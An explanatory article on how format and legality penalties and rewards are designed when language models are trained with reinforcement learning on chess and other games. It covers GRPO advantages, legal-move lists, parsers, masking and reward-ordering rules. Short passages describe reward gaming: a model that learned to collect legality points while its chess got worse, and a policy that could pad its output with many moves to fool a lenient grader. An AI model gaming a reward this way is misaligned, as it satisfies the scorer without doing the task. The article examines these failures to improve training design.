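# Format and legality penalties when training language models with reinforcement learning on games

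## How games are used to train language models, and what counts as an invalid output

Format and legality penalties are deductions from a language model's score while it is being trained on a game. A trainer applies a format penalty when the model writes something that a program cannot read as a move, and a legality penalty when it names a move that the rules forbid. Many trainers instead give small rewards for correct form and legal moves. Both methods are part of reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reinforcement learning mainly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

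Games, especially chess, fit that description well. A short program can list every legal move in a position and check exactly whether a proposed move is legal, and a chess engine (software that plays far better than any human) can grade the move. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) uses chess as its test case for these reasons. Chess positions are also plentiful. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) draws about 19,200 training examples from puzzles on the free chess site Lichess.

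A language model can produce invalid outputs because it writes text, whereas a conventional chess program chooses only from the legal moves. The text may be three paragraphs of analysis with no move at the end, or it may give a move for a piece that has already been captured.

### One position through the training loop

Take a position from a beginners' game in which White can give checkmate at once. White's queen on h5 and bishop on c4 both bear on the pawn on f7, next to the black king. The trainer first has to turn the board into text, usually with Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which writes a whole position on one line: the pieces row by row, then the side to move, the castling rights and three smaller fields. Here the line reads:

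`r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4`

Moves also need a notation. Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), used in chess books, names the piece and its destination, so the mating move is Qxf7#, with x for a capture and # for checkmate. The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format, used by engines, gives only the start and target squares, so the same move is h5f7. Zhang and colleagues require their model to use UCI, partly because the check and checkmate signs in SAN can reveal how good a move is.

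The prompt then holds the FEN line, instructions on how to answer and, in many training runs, a list of the legal moves. Hwang and colleagues tell the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its move inside another. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. The trainer can therefore sample several different outputs from the same prompt, and each one is called a rollout. (Where training runs over whole games, a rollout is one sampled game.) Liu, He and colleagues (2025) sampled eight rollouts per position when they trained their own chess model in *ChessArena*.

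A parser, which is ordinary code that doesn't evaluate chess moves, searches each rollout for the answer tags and extracts the text between them. A legality checker then tests whether that text is a legal move in the position. If it is, a third component grades the move. This grade is the task reward, the part of the reward that depends on playing well. Hwang and colleagues tried two versions of it. The first gives 1 for the puzzle's best move and 0 for anything else. The second uses a separate neural network to estimate the chance of winning after the move, on a scale from 0 to 1.

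Suppose the trainer samples four rollouts from the position above and scores them on the second kind of scale, which gives 0 to any unreadable or illegal output. The rewards are invented for illustration, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Final answer in the rollout | Parser finds | Under the rules | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h5f7, inside the answer tags | h5f7 | legal, checkmate | 1.0 | +1.72 |
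| h5h7, inside the answer tags | h5h7 | legal, loses the queen | 0.1 | −0.42 |
| h5h8, inside the answer tags | h5h8 | illegal | 0 | −0.65 |
| "Taking on f7 is mate", no tags | nothing | cannot be checked | 0 | −0.65 |

The advantage comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that all three of these research groups use and that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Some older methods train a second network to predict how much reward a prompt ought to yield. GRPO skips that network and compares each rollout with the others from the same prompt. For a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

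Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.275 and the standard deviation about 0.42. The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Two further terms keep each update small. GRPO computes the ratio between a rollout's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that produced it. The objective stops rewarding a change once it pushes this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. An optional KL penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference model.

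The formula depends only on reward differences within the group. If all four rollouts had earned 0, every numerator would be 0 and the position would have provided no signal about which output to reinforce.

### Malformed, illegal, or merely bad

The table shows three kinds of failure. An output is malformed if the parser cannot extract a move from it. The sentence without tags is malformed even though it names the right move. An illegal move can be parsed but is forbidden in the current position. For example, h5h8 is illegal because the queen would have to jump over the pawn on h7. Malformed outputs and illegal moves are both invalid. The move h5h7 is valid but bad, because White loses a queen for a pawn, and only the task reward should penalize it.

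Unreadable and illegal outputs are worth distinguishing because a model can produce one often and the other rarely. Liu and colleagues recorded both on ChessArena, their platform for games between language models. When playing without a list of legal moves, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 produced unreadable outputs in 51.1% of its attempts and illegal moves in 1.6%. For DeepSeek-V3 under the same condition, the rates were 1.4% and 40.8%. Despite its formatting errors, o3 chose good moves more often than any other language model on the platform, and it usually got the format right on a later try. A penalty for illegal moves would rarely have applied to o3, and a reward for correct format would have done little to improve DeepSeek-V3.

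Which outputs count as invalid depends on the parser. In SAN, for example, "Nd2" is ambiguous if two knights can reach d2. The parser in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) rejects ambiguous moves, and the study counts everything its parser rejects, including unreadable answers, as illegal moves. Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform for matches between models, corrects such small defects and continues the game, according to *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The same string can therefore count as a move in one study and a violation in another, so illegal move rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

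The consequence of an invalid output also varies by game. In Game Arena's chess, a model loses the game after four failed attempts at one move. In its poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold, whichever the betting allows. In Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, the player forfeits a turn.

### Where the format reward came from

The policy receives a format reward for putting its answer in the required form, whatever the answer is, and a legality reward for making any move the rules allow. Format rewards are widely used in large part because of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Zhang and colleagues summarise its training as a combination of GRPO, rule-based correctness checks and explicit constraints on the form of the output. Chess researchers adopted the idea within months. Hwang and colleagues, who cite DeepSeek-R1 for their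 tags, give a reward of 1 for an output with proper reasoning and answer tags and 0 otherwise, along with a similar reward for writing in English.

Trainers want readable outputs because an unreadable one gives them no information about the quality of play. The fourth rollout in the table names the mate, but the parser finds no move, so the update discourages it more strongly (−0.65) than the rollout that gives away the queen (−0.42). A format reward would, if anything, discourage the fourth rollout further, because the others used the tags and would receive the extra reward. The trainer hopes that later samples will put the mate inside the tags, where it can earn the task reward.

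The format reward matters most at the start of a run. When every rollout in a group is unreadable, they all receive a task reward of 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. With a format reward, a single readable answer in a group of eight gets a positive advantage, even if the move is poor.

### How often models fail to produce a legal move

In ChessArena, a model forfeits if it cannot give a legal move after five retries. Of 1,218 games, 31.1% ended in forfeit and 25.2% in checkmate, so about 55% of the decisive games (those with a winner) ended because one side failed to produce a legal move. Both percentages must be shares of all games, although Liu and colleagues describe them as shares of the decisive games. They add up to 56.3%, which matches the paper's figure of over 56% for decisive games among all games. The paper's table of wins also lists 353 forfeits, whereas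 31.1% of the decisive games would be about 213. A player that chose legal moves at random won 91 games, 87 of them by forfeit.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and a second test from that period gave similar results. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. The model could ask for the board and the legal moves before choosing. The 29 models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly attempting invalid actions or running out of turns without moving. The 15 reasoning models lost 24.4% of their games this way. The random opponent checkmated the first group in 2.8% of games and the second group in none, so the models rarely lost by being outplayed. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games through instruction errors,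 and o3 lost none that way. The group averages exclude more than ten other models that scored zero, often because of the same errors.

In 2026, the rate of invalid chess output varied widely between models. In September, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reported how often models available that February had to retry after an invalid move when they weren't given a list of legal moves. Google's Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (January 2026) puts the rate of unreadable answers alone at 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning and 14.4% for Claude Opus. Smaller and older models still do poorly. According to *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model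 Decisions?* (September 2026), GPT-4.1-mini and Kimi-K2 usually wrote a readable move, but it was legal only about half the time. Several open models often gave a fluent explanation followed by an unreadable or illegal move.

The studies differ on when in a game errors occur. In Game Arena, the weaker models used only about 10–20% of their retries in the first half of the game, perhaps because they had memorised standard openings. A frequent mistake later in the game was leaving the king in check. In ChessArena, the share of illegal moves fell from 5.4% of attempts in the first 40 moves to 1.8% after move 160. Most players there were given a list of legal moves, which tends to shrink as pieces leave the board. The fall also reflects a survivor effect, since a game reaches move 160 only if neither side has forfeited.

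The best evidence for the newest models is a public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. One column, which appears to give the share of outputs that are legal moves, lists 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026, over just 11 games). If that reading is right and errors are independent, a model with a 98.2% rate would make at least one invalid attempt in about half of all 40-move games. Chessbenchllm allows one retry before a forfeit, which on the same assumptions would reduce forfeits to roughly 1% of games. The real figure is probably higher, because a model that fails on a position once is likely to fail on it again.

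Researchers who train models on games mostly start from much smaller models, for which illegal moves are still a large problem. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that they later trained, made legal moves 9.8% of the time when it wasn't given a list of them. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts has a 44% chance of containing no legal move. The share of such groups would be higher across a real training set, because positions vary in difficulty and the hard ones produce a disproportionate number of them.

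## Deciding what the model is shown and how its move is read

A trainer can prevent many invalid outputs before setting any penalty by changing the prompt, the notation or the parser. These choices also affect which mistakes a penalty punishes. An illegal move is usually a mistake about the board, but if the prompt lists the legal moves, it is mostly a copying mistake.

### Listing the legal moves

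Hwang and colleagues directly tested the effect of listing the legal moves in the prompt. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on chess puzzles with GRPO, once with the list and once without. Both versions used FEN for the board, SAN for the moves and a reward based on the estimated chance of winning. The models improved with the list, but neither learned anything meaningful without it. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models know too little chess to tell possible moves from impossible ones.

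Listing the legal moves in the prompt gives nearly every rollout a graded reward, because even a random pick from the list is legal. Without the list, a weak model fills many GRPO groups with illegal moves that all score 0, and it learns no chess from those groups.

Listing the legal moves in the prompt matters even in tic-tac-toe, where a player has at most nine to choose from. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2 2B, a small open model from Google, to play the game with this list in the prompt. Its average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game. The researchers call the list essential for high performance.

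The main argument against giving the model a list of legal moves is that someone has to supply it every time the model plays, and that a model which always has it gets little practice at working out the rules. Some ready-made environments include the list by default. The chess environment in *AutoHarness* (2026) prints the valid moves under the board, and the researchers had to remove them to test models without them. Letting the model request the list, as Kolasani and colleagues do, keeps the prompt short but adds a command that a weak model can get wrong.

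### Why SAN beat UCI

Hwang and colleagues also varied the move notation while keeping the list. Both models learned with SAN and did much worse with UCI. The body of the paper reports only that UCI brought no measurable improvement, while the appendix describes a substantial drop. Showing the board as FEN, as a record of all the moves so far, or as both gave similar results.

Hwang and colleagues suspect the cause is familiarity. Chess books and websites mostly use SAN, so a language model has probably seen far more of it in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

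Zhang and colleagues' reason for avoiding SAN suggests a different explanation, which is that the signs for check (+) and mate (#) in a list of legal moves can give away the answer. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, the trained Qwen2.5-3B gets a list of 44 moves, of which only Qg7# carries the mate sign. The model answers Qg7#, but its reasoning puts the black king in "the center square" when the king is in the corner. It could have found the move by looking for the # alone. This problem is worse in puzzles than in ordinary games, because every puzzle leads to a tactical win, often through checks and mates.

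SAN's piece letters and capture signs also show the model which piece moves and whether it captures. With UCI, the model has to look these up in the FEN line. A SAN list therefore spares the model some board tracking, which all six models that Hwang and colleagues tested were very bad at. They scored 0% when asked for the position after one to five moves.

Keeping SAN but deleting + and # from the list could separate these explanations. If accuracy held up, the signs would not be the reason. Neither group reports trying this. Zhang and colleagues' models did learn with plain GRPO and a UCI list, but they used 100,000 positions instead of about 19,200, and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Until someone runs the test, SAN without the two signs looks like the sensible default for a small model, because it keeps the familiar notation and removes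 the most obvious hint.

### A strict or a lenient parser

Zhang and colleagues' parser accepts only one lowercase UCI string inside one pair of tags, and the string must exactly match a listed move. Castling must be written as the king's move (e1g1), and a promotion must include the letter of the new piece (e7e8q). Schmied and colleagues use a looser parser that searches the output for the pattern "ACTION=X". It requires no tags around the reasoning, because they wanted the model to be free to change how it reasons.

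A lenient parser lets more outputs receive the task reward. In the previous section's table of four rollouts, it could have recognised the move in "Taking on f7 is mate" and let that output earn the reward. But it can also credit the wrong move. If it takes the first move it finds in "h5h7 loses the queen, so h5f7", it returns h5h7, and the policy gets a low reward for a correct answer. If it instead graded the best legal move found anywhere in the text, the policy could learn to list many moves to raise its reward.

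Strict parsing avoids this but penalizes slips unrelated to chess, such as a misplaced capital letter. It can also clash with the prompt. Hwang and colleagues ask for only the piece and the destination square, with examples like Nf3, yet their move list contains strings like Qg7#. A parser for that prompt should treat Qg7 and Qg7# as the same move. A reasonable compromise is to require the move in one marked place, then have code fix case, spaces, and check and checkmate signs before the legality check.

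### Retries, forfeits and substitute moves

In puzzle training an invalid rollout gets its low score and the run goes on. In a full game, something has to happen next.

The harshest rule is immediate forfeit, where one illegal move loses the game. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) use it in *Mixture of Masters* when they test small chess models against the engine Stockfish. The rule is simple and shows clearly whether a model can play unaided, but even a small error rate can lose many games. They cite an earlier model of the same kind whose moves were legal 99.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would forfeit about one in six games of 90 moves.

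Retries make this less severe. Zhang and colleagues allow three attempts per move when they test full games. Kolasani and colleagues also match the retry message to the error. After an unreadable answer, the model gets a reminder of the three commands it may use, and after an illegal move, it gets the rejected move and the position again. During training, though, if only the final attempt affects the reward, nothing discourages the first mistake.

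A third option is to play some legal move on the model's behalf. *Mastering Da Vinci Code* (2025), a study of agents for a tile-guessing game, replaces unreadable or illegal answers with a default action or, as a last resort, a random legal guess. The game always continues, but its result then depends partly on moves the model never chose. If a substitute move happened to win during training, the win would reward the invalid output that triggered it. Schmied and colleagues also substitute a random action but subtract 5 from the reward each time, so a lucky substitute is less likely to reward an invalid output. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), which trains a card-playing agent that is not a language model, rules out random substitutes in testing because they would hide the positions where the agent is undecided.

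When two players are learning, one player's invalid output can also distort the other's training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models play repeated games with two actions, each tied to a single token (the unit of text that a model produces at each step). A model that produces any other token gets a fixed penalty. If one player produces an illegal token, the researchers discard the turn for the player who acted legally, because its result would give no information about that player's choice.

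### Verbalized Action Masking

Listing the legal moves makes it easy for the model to pick a legal one, but doesn't make it try different moves. Zhang and colleagues designed Verbalized Action Masking (VAM) to get the model to try more of them. An action mask restricts the model to a given set of moves, and VAM writes the mask into the prompt as text.

The prompt contains the position, all the legal moves in UCI and a second list of allowed moves, which is the mask M. The model answers with one move inside tags. The reward for move a in position s is then

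R(s, a) = μ(s, a) if a is in M, and −P otherwise,

where μ is a grade between 0 and 1 from Stockfish and P is a fixed positive penalty. An answer outside the mask also ends the rollout. The penalty covers malformed outputs and illegal moves, and also legal moves that are missing from the allowed list.

The model can still write a forbidden move, but it loses reward when it does. Suppose the policy puts probability p on answers outside the mask, each of which receives a penalty P, and earns an average reward of m on the rest. Its expected reward is (1 − p)m − pP. As P grows, even a tiny p loses more reward than good play can earn, so in the limit the best policy never answers outside the mask. A training run may not reach that policy. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so doubling P doesn't double how strongly training discourages forbidden moves.

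The second part of VAM is pruning, which works as follows:

1. The trainer takes the move with the highest Stockfish grade as the target and samples a group of eight rollouts.
2. If none of them chose the target, the trainer deletes every allowed move that did come up from the mask and samples eight more rollouts with the shorter list.
3. This repeats until the target appears, for at most four rounds.
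4. GRPO then treats each round as a separate group and learns from all of them.

In the mating position from the previous section, the first eight rollouts might choose g1f3 five times, h5h7 twice and the illegal h5h8 once. The trainer removes g1f3 and h5h7 from the move list in the prompt and samples again. Choosing either move now incurs the penalty, although both are legal, and the mate h5f7 is still on the list. Because the shorter list is part of the new prompt, the new rollouts are still ordinary samples from the policy, as GRPO requires.

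In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues built a training set for comparison by drawing eight answers for each of 100,000 positions and keeping those that matched the puzzle's solution. The 3B model matched it in 5.73% of answers and the 7B model in 8.90%. At those average rates, a group of eight would miss the solution at least 62% of the time for the 3B model and at least 47% for the 7B model, though the sampling settings differed somewhat from those used in GRPO. A group without the best move can still teach the model to prefer a decent move to a bad one, but it can't reinforce the best one.

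On 10,000 held-out puzzles, VAM reached higher accuracy than plain GRPO with both models, given the same training positions and number of rollouts. The 3B model with VAM overtook the 7B model without it. The paper plots learning curves but doesn't tabulate final scores. VAM's prompt describes the allowed moves as a shortlist of "often-promising" candidates and gives more advice on how to think than the baseline prompt, and either difference could account for some of the gain.

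The full-game result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues played 50 games against Stockfish at each of two search depths, on its lowest skill level, and measured average centipawn loss, the amount by which each move worsens the position in hundredths of a pawn. VAM had a lower average loss than GRPO at both depths. But the VAM models had trained on positions from games against Stockfish, while the GRPO baseline apparently trained on the fixed set of positions, since its settings list no such opponent. Zhang and colleagues also found that VAM models played full games better when trained on positions from games than when trained on the fixed set. Some of VAM's lead therefore probably comes from the training positions rather than the pruning.

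### Masks before language models

VAM adapts an older method that prevents illegal moves. A conventional game-playing network gives every move a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A mask replaces the scores of illegal moves with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, so their probabilities become practically zero.

By 2020 several well-known game-playing systems used masks, usually with little explanation. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explained why the method is sound. If four actions have equal scores, each has probability 0.25. Masking the third action as invalid raises the others to 0.33. If the agent then picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, the update to the four scores is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), compared with (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without a mask. The mask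 either leaves each score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the result is a correct gradient for the masked policy, and it is exactly zero for the invalid action.

They then compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game, where the agent had to harvest resources. A larger map means more invalid actions. The table gives the average return. The penalty column gives the best result from four settings (0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1), and the last column gives results for agents that trained with a mask and then played without it.

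| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 maps, agents with a negative penalty almost stopped choosing invalid units but harvested almost nothing. They had learned to avoid invalid choices before they learned how to earn a reward. But these agents started from random behaviour, whereas a language model given a list of legal moves starts much closer to a reward.

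### Blocking illegal tokens

A language model writes a move one token at a time, so a mask has to act on every token. In constrained decoding, software does this by blocking any token that could not lead to a valid answer and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If the software has a list of legal moves, it can guarantee that the final answer is legal.

Masking guarantees a legal move but can distort which one is chosen. Suppose a model that writes one character at a time is about to write the illegal move h5h8. After "h5h", the legal continuations are 3, 4, 6 and 7. If the model gave the 8 a probability of 0.95, the other four share at most 0.05, and the mask multiplies each of them by at least 20. The output might be h5h7, a move that gives away the queen and had a low probability before masking. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the total probability on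 permitted tokens the feasible mass, α. Each step divides the permitted probabilities by that step's α, so the probability of a complete move is multiplied by 1/α at every step. Moves that begin with the same characters as a likely illegal move therefore gain the most.

Researchers disagree on how much this matters. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models below about three billion parameters can give correctly formatted but wrong answers when a rigid format leaves no room for intermediate steps. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and traced most of the apparent harm to differences in prompts and output formats, not to the blocking itself. Both findings can hold if the harm comes from constraining the reasoning. For a chess model, that suggests leaving the reasoning unconstrained and applying the mask only inside the answer tags.

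Constrained decoding can also run during reinforcement learning. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) did this in *GrammarRL* with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, on translation into written sign-language glosses, text classification and finding names in text. They constrained every rollout to be valid, arguing that comparing valid with invalid outputs teaches little when most samples are invalid, whereas a group of valid outputs can differ only in quality. Training improved results by 9.8 points on average over the untrained model with the same constraints.

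Tuccio and colleagues used the mask only to produce the rollouts, and calculated the probabilities for the update without it. They did this because masking rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, so a token the model had rated very unlikely can look almost certain. Huang and Ontañón had tried much the same combination and called it naive masking. It scored well in their game, but the policy changed far more sharply between updates than with the ordinary mask. On the largest map, it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the ordinary mask. Tuccio and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should limit such changes.

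### What a model doesn't learn behind a mask

With an ordinary mask, the update for an invalid action is zero, so the model gets no direct signal that the action is invalid. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested the effects of this in Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting, using conventional networks. Agents trained with a mask scored between 30.4 and 45.6, depending on the network. When the researchers removed the true mask, all the agents' scores fell to −0.9. The networks represented situations where an action was valid in almost the same way as situations where it wasn't.

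Huang and Ontañón saw a milder decline, perhaps because their mask covered only the choice of units. The agent could still pick invalid details for an action, so it had to learn some of the rules itself.

To fix this, Zabounidis and colleagues keep the mask during training but also train the network to predict which actions are valid, so that its predictions can replace the mask during play. With this addition, the largest network scored 43.2 without the true mask. Someone training a language model on chess could try something similar by mixing in questions such as "Is h5h8 legal here?", which a legality checker can grade.

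Training without a mask can also do harm by suppressing valid actions. In the same experiments, agents without a mask tried to go downstairs where there were no stairs, and the updates made that action less likely everywhere, including on staircases. Its probability where it was valid fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. The effect was strongest for actions that were rarely valid. The same might happen to castling in chess, since e1g1 is illegal in most positions and a legality penalty might make it rarer even where it is the best move. Zabounidis and colleagues didn't test language models, so this is only a risk, but a trainer can check for it by comparing how often the model castles, when it legally can, before and after training.

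## Setting the size of rewards and penalties

Because GRPO compares rewards only within a group, adding 5 to every reward or doubling every reward changes nothing. The trainer therefore has to choose how far the reward for an illegal move falls below the reward for a loss, relative to the gap between a loss and a win.

### Additive, gated and terminating rewards

An additive reward sums the parts:

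R = w₁ × format + w₂ × legality + w₃ × task

The format and legality scores are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The task reward is 0 when there is no legal move to grade. The trainer chooses a weight for each of the three. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which trains models on a board game small enough to solve completely, gives format and legality equal weight.

A gated reward pays for good play only after both checks:

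R = task, if the output is readable and legal, and −P otherwise

In games with multiple moves, a terminating penalty subtracts P from the reward for an invalid output and ends the game. A single-move puzzle ends after one output anyway, so there a terminating penalty is the same as a gated reward.

*ToTRL* (2025) uses a stricter gate to train a model on Sudoku and on alphametic puzzles, in which letters stand for digits in a sum. It gives +1 for a well-formed and completely correct answer and −1 for anything else.

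Suppose a model that can barely play produces four malformed outputs, three illegal moves and one legal but poor move, which the engine grades 0.1. With all three weights and P set to 1, the designs give these results:

| Output | Additive: reward | Advantage | Gated: reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed (4) | 0 | −0.88 | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | 0 |
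| Illegal (3) | 1 | +0.50 | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | 0 |
| Legal, poor (1) | 2.1 | +2.03 | 0.1 | +2.65 | −1 | 0 |

With the additive reward, this model learns in steps. Illegal moves get a positive advantage because most of the group scores lower, so the model first learns to write something readable. The gated reward treats malformed and illegal outputs alike and reinforces only the legal move. The all-or-nothing reward provides no training signal until a rollout solves the puzzle. That was workable in *ToTRL* because the starting model, Qwen3-8B, already scored 66% on small Sudokus and 93% on alphametic puzzles.

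In GRPO, an additive reward with weights w₁ for format, w₂ for legality and w₃ for the task is equivalent to a gated reward with two penalties, the larger one for malformed outputs. Subtracting w₁ + w₂ from every output's reward doesn't change the advantages. After the subtraction, a legal move earns w₃ × task, an illegal move earns −w₂ and a malformed output earns −(w₁ + w₂). For correctly formatted moves, an additive reward with a legality weight of 1 and a task weight of 0.2 is therefore equivalent to a gated reward with a penalty of 1 / 0.2 = 5.

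In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) first trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters to play chess using an additive reward, the sum of a legality term and a quality term. The paper reports that the model learned to collect the legality points and that its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar then switched to a gated reward. Invalid outputs and false claims of checkmate score −1, and other legal moves score exp(−c/120), where c is the number of centipawns the move loses compared with the engine's choice. A move that loses 50 centipawns earns about 0.66, and one that loses 200 earns about 0.19.

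With the gate, the share of legal moves on 100 test positions rose from 38% to 52%, while agreement with the engine's top move rose only from 9% to 10%. So the gated run avoided the decline but didn't make the model noticeably stronger. Kshirsagar credits the gate itself, but if illegal moves earned no quality points in the earlier version, the algebra above suggests that the weights were the problem. A sum with a smaller legality term might have worked just as well. The paper doesn't give the weights of the abandoned reward, so this is a guess.

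A gate can also work in the opposite direction, giving the easy reward only when the model achieves the hard one. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran too long. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under ordinary GRPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong school students, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. In chess, this kind of gate would reward legality only when the move is also good, so a model that can't yet find good moves would get no legality signal.

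### An invalid output must score below the worst legal result

Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1, and an illegal move ends the game with −P. In a position where the model would win with probability p and otherwise lose, playing on is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and an illegal move ends the game with a score of −P. If the model's chance of winning is p, legal play has an expected score of 2p − 1, so an illegal move is better whenever p < (1 − P)/2. With P = 0, an illegal move is better whenever the model is more likely to lose than win. With P = 0.5, it is better whenever the chance of winning is below 25%. With P = 1, it is never better, but it is no worse than legal play when the model is certain to lose. Legal play is strictly better in every position only if P is greater than 1.

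The general rule, which can be called the ordering condition, is

reward for an invalid output < lowest total reward for a legal result

It is easy to break the rule that an illegal move must score lower than a loss by accident. Code that grades a game often starts the reward at 0 and changes it only when someone wins. If an illegal move ends the game early, the reward stays at 0, which is better than the reward for losing. When illegal moves have a task reward of 0 and losses −1, adding a legality bonus fixes this only if the legality weight is larger than the task weight.

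An invalid output has to score less than the worst legal result after all deductions. If a loss scores −1 and the penalty for a long answer is up to 1 point, the worst legal result is −2, so an invalid output must score below −2.

*MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents on games and other tasks, gives 10 for a win, −10 for a loss, 0 for an episode without a clear result and a penalty of 0.5 for an invalid action. If the game always continues to a result, this meets the condition, because an invalid action only slightly lowers the score for that result. If invalid actions could end the game or use up its turns, a player could finish on −0.5 instead of −10. Even if the penalty applied to every invalid action, a player who stalled with 19 of them would finish on −9.5, which is still better than the −10 for a loss.

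When rewards for valid outputs fall between 0 and 1, as with engine grades, any negative score is enough to rank invalid outputs below valid ones. Any positive penalty would therefore work for Zhang and colleagues, though they don't publish the one they used.

Ending the game also makes the number of points lost to a violation depend on the position. The model loses the value of playing on, 2p − 1, plus the penalty P. With P = 2, an illegal move loses 3 points in a won position and 1 point in a lost one. A model that can't yet play is losing in nearly every position, so its violations mostly lose it close to 1 point. It also reaches few late positions. If it breaks the rules on 5% of its moves, at most 13% of its games last beyond 40 moves.

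The ordering condition sets a minimum penalty, but there is little direct evidence on how much larger the penalty should be. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) made a controlled comparison outside games, in which models turned written descriptions into business process diagrams. Valid diagrams scored between 0 and 1 for quality, while invalid ones scored −1 in one setting and 0 in the other. After supervised fine-tuning, the choice made no measurable difference to Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the penalty lowered the score for following the notation's rules from 0.888 to 0.750 and raised the score for readability from 0.923 to 0.964. Qwen produced 104 valid diagrams out of 105 without the penalty and 101 with it.

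That fits the ordering condition, because typical valid diagrams scored far above 0 and even the milder setting kept invalid outputs well below them. The change in quality is harder to explain. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept Qwen from settling on one simple template, and they got a similar drop when they started from the Qwen model without fine-tuning. But training runs varied a lot. Two runs of the untuned Llama model with mathematically identical rewards gave 39 and 88 valid diagrams.

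### When the penalty is too large

A GRPO group of eight games might have three wins (+1), four losses (−1) and one game that ends with an illegal move (−P). With P = 2, the mean reward is (3 − 4 − 2)/8 = −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 1.11. A loss is worse than average, so it gets an advantage of (−1 + 0.375)/1.11, or about −0.56.

With P = 10, the mean falls to −1.375. A loss is now better than average and gets an advantage of +0.11, so the update reinforces losing games.

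| Penalty P | Win | Loss | Illegal move | Gap between win and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.21 | −0.94 | +0.13 | 2.16 |
| 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
| 2 | +1.24 | −0.56 | −1.46 | 1.80 |
| 7 | +0.82 | 0 | −2.45 | 0.82 |
| 10 | +0.70 | +0.11 | −2.55 | 0.59 |
| no limit | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 |

The row for P = 0 shows the ordering condition failing, since the illegal move itself gets a positive advantage. At the other end, losses turn positive once P exceeds 7. For a group with w wins and k illegal moves, the threshold is

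P > 1 + 2w/k

and the number of losses makes no difference. With one win and two illegal moves, the threshold is only 2. No single penalty is therefore below the threshold in every group, and a weak model, which wins rarely and breaks the rules often, reaches it soonest.

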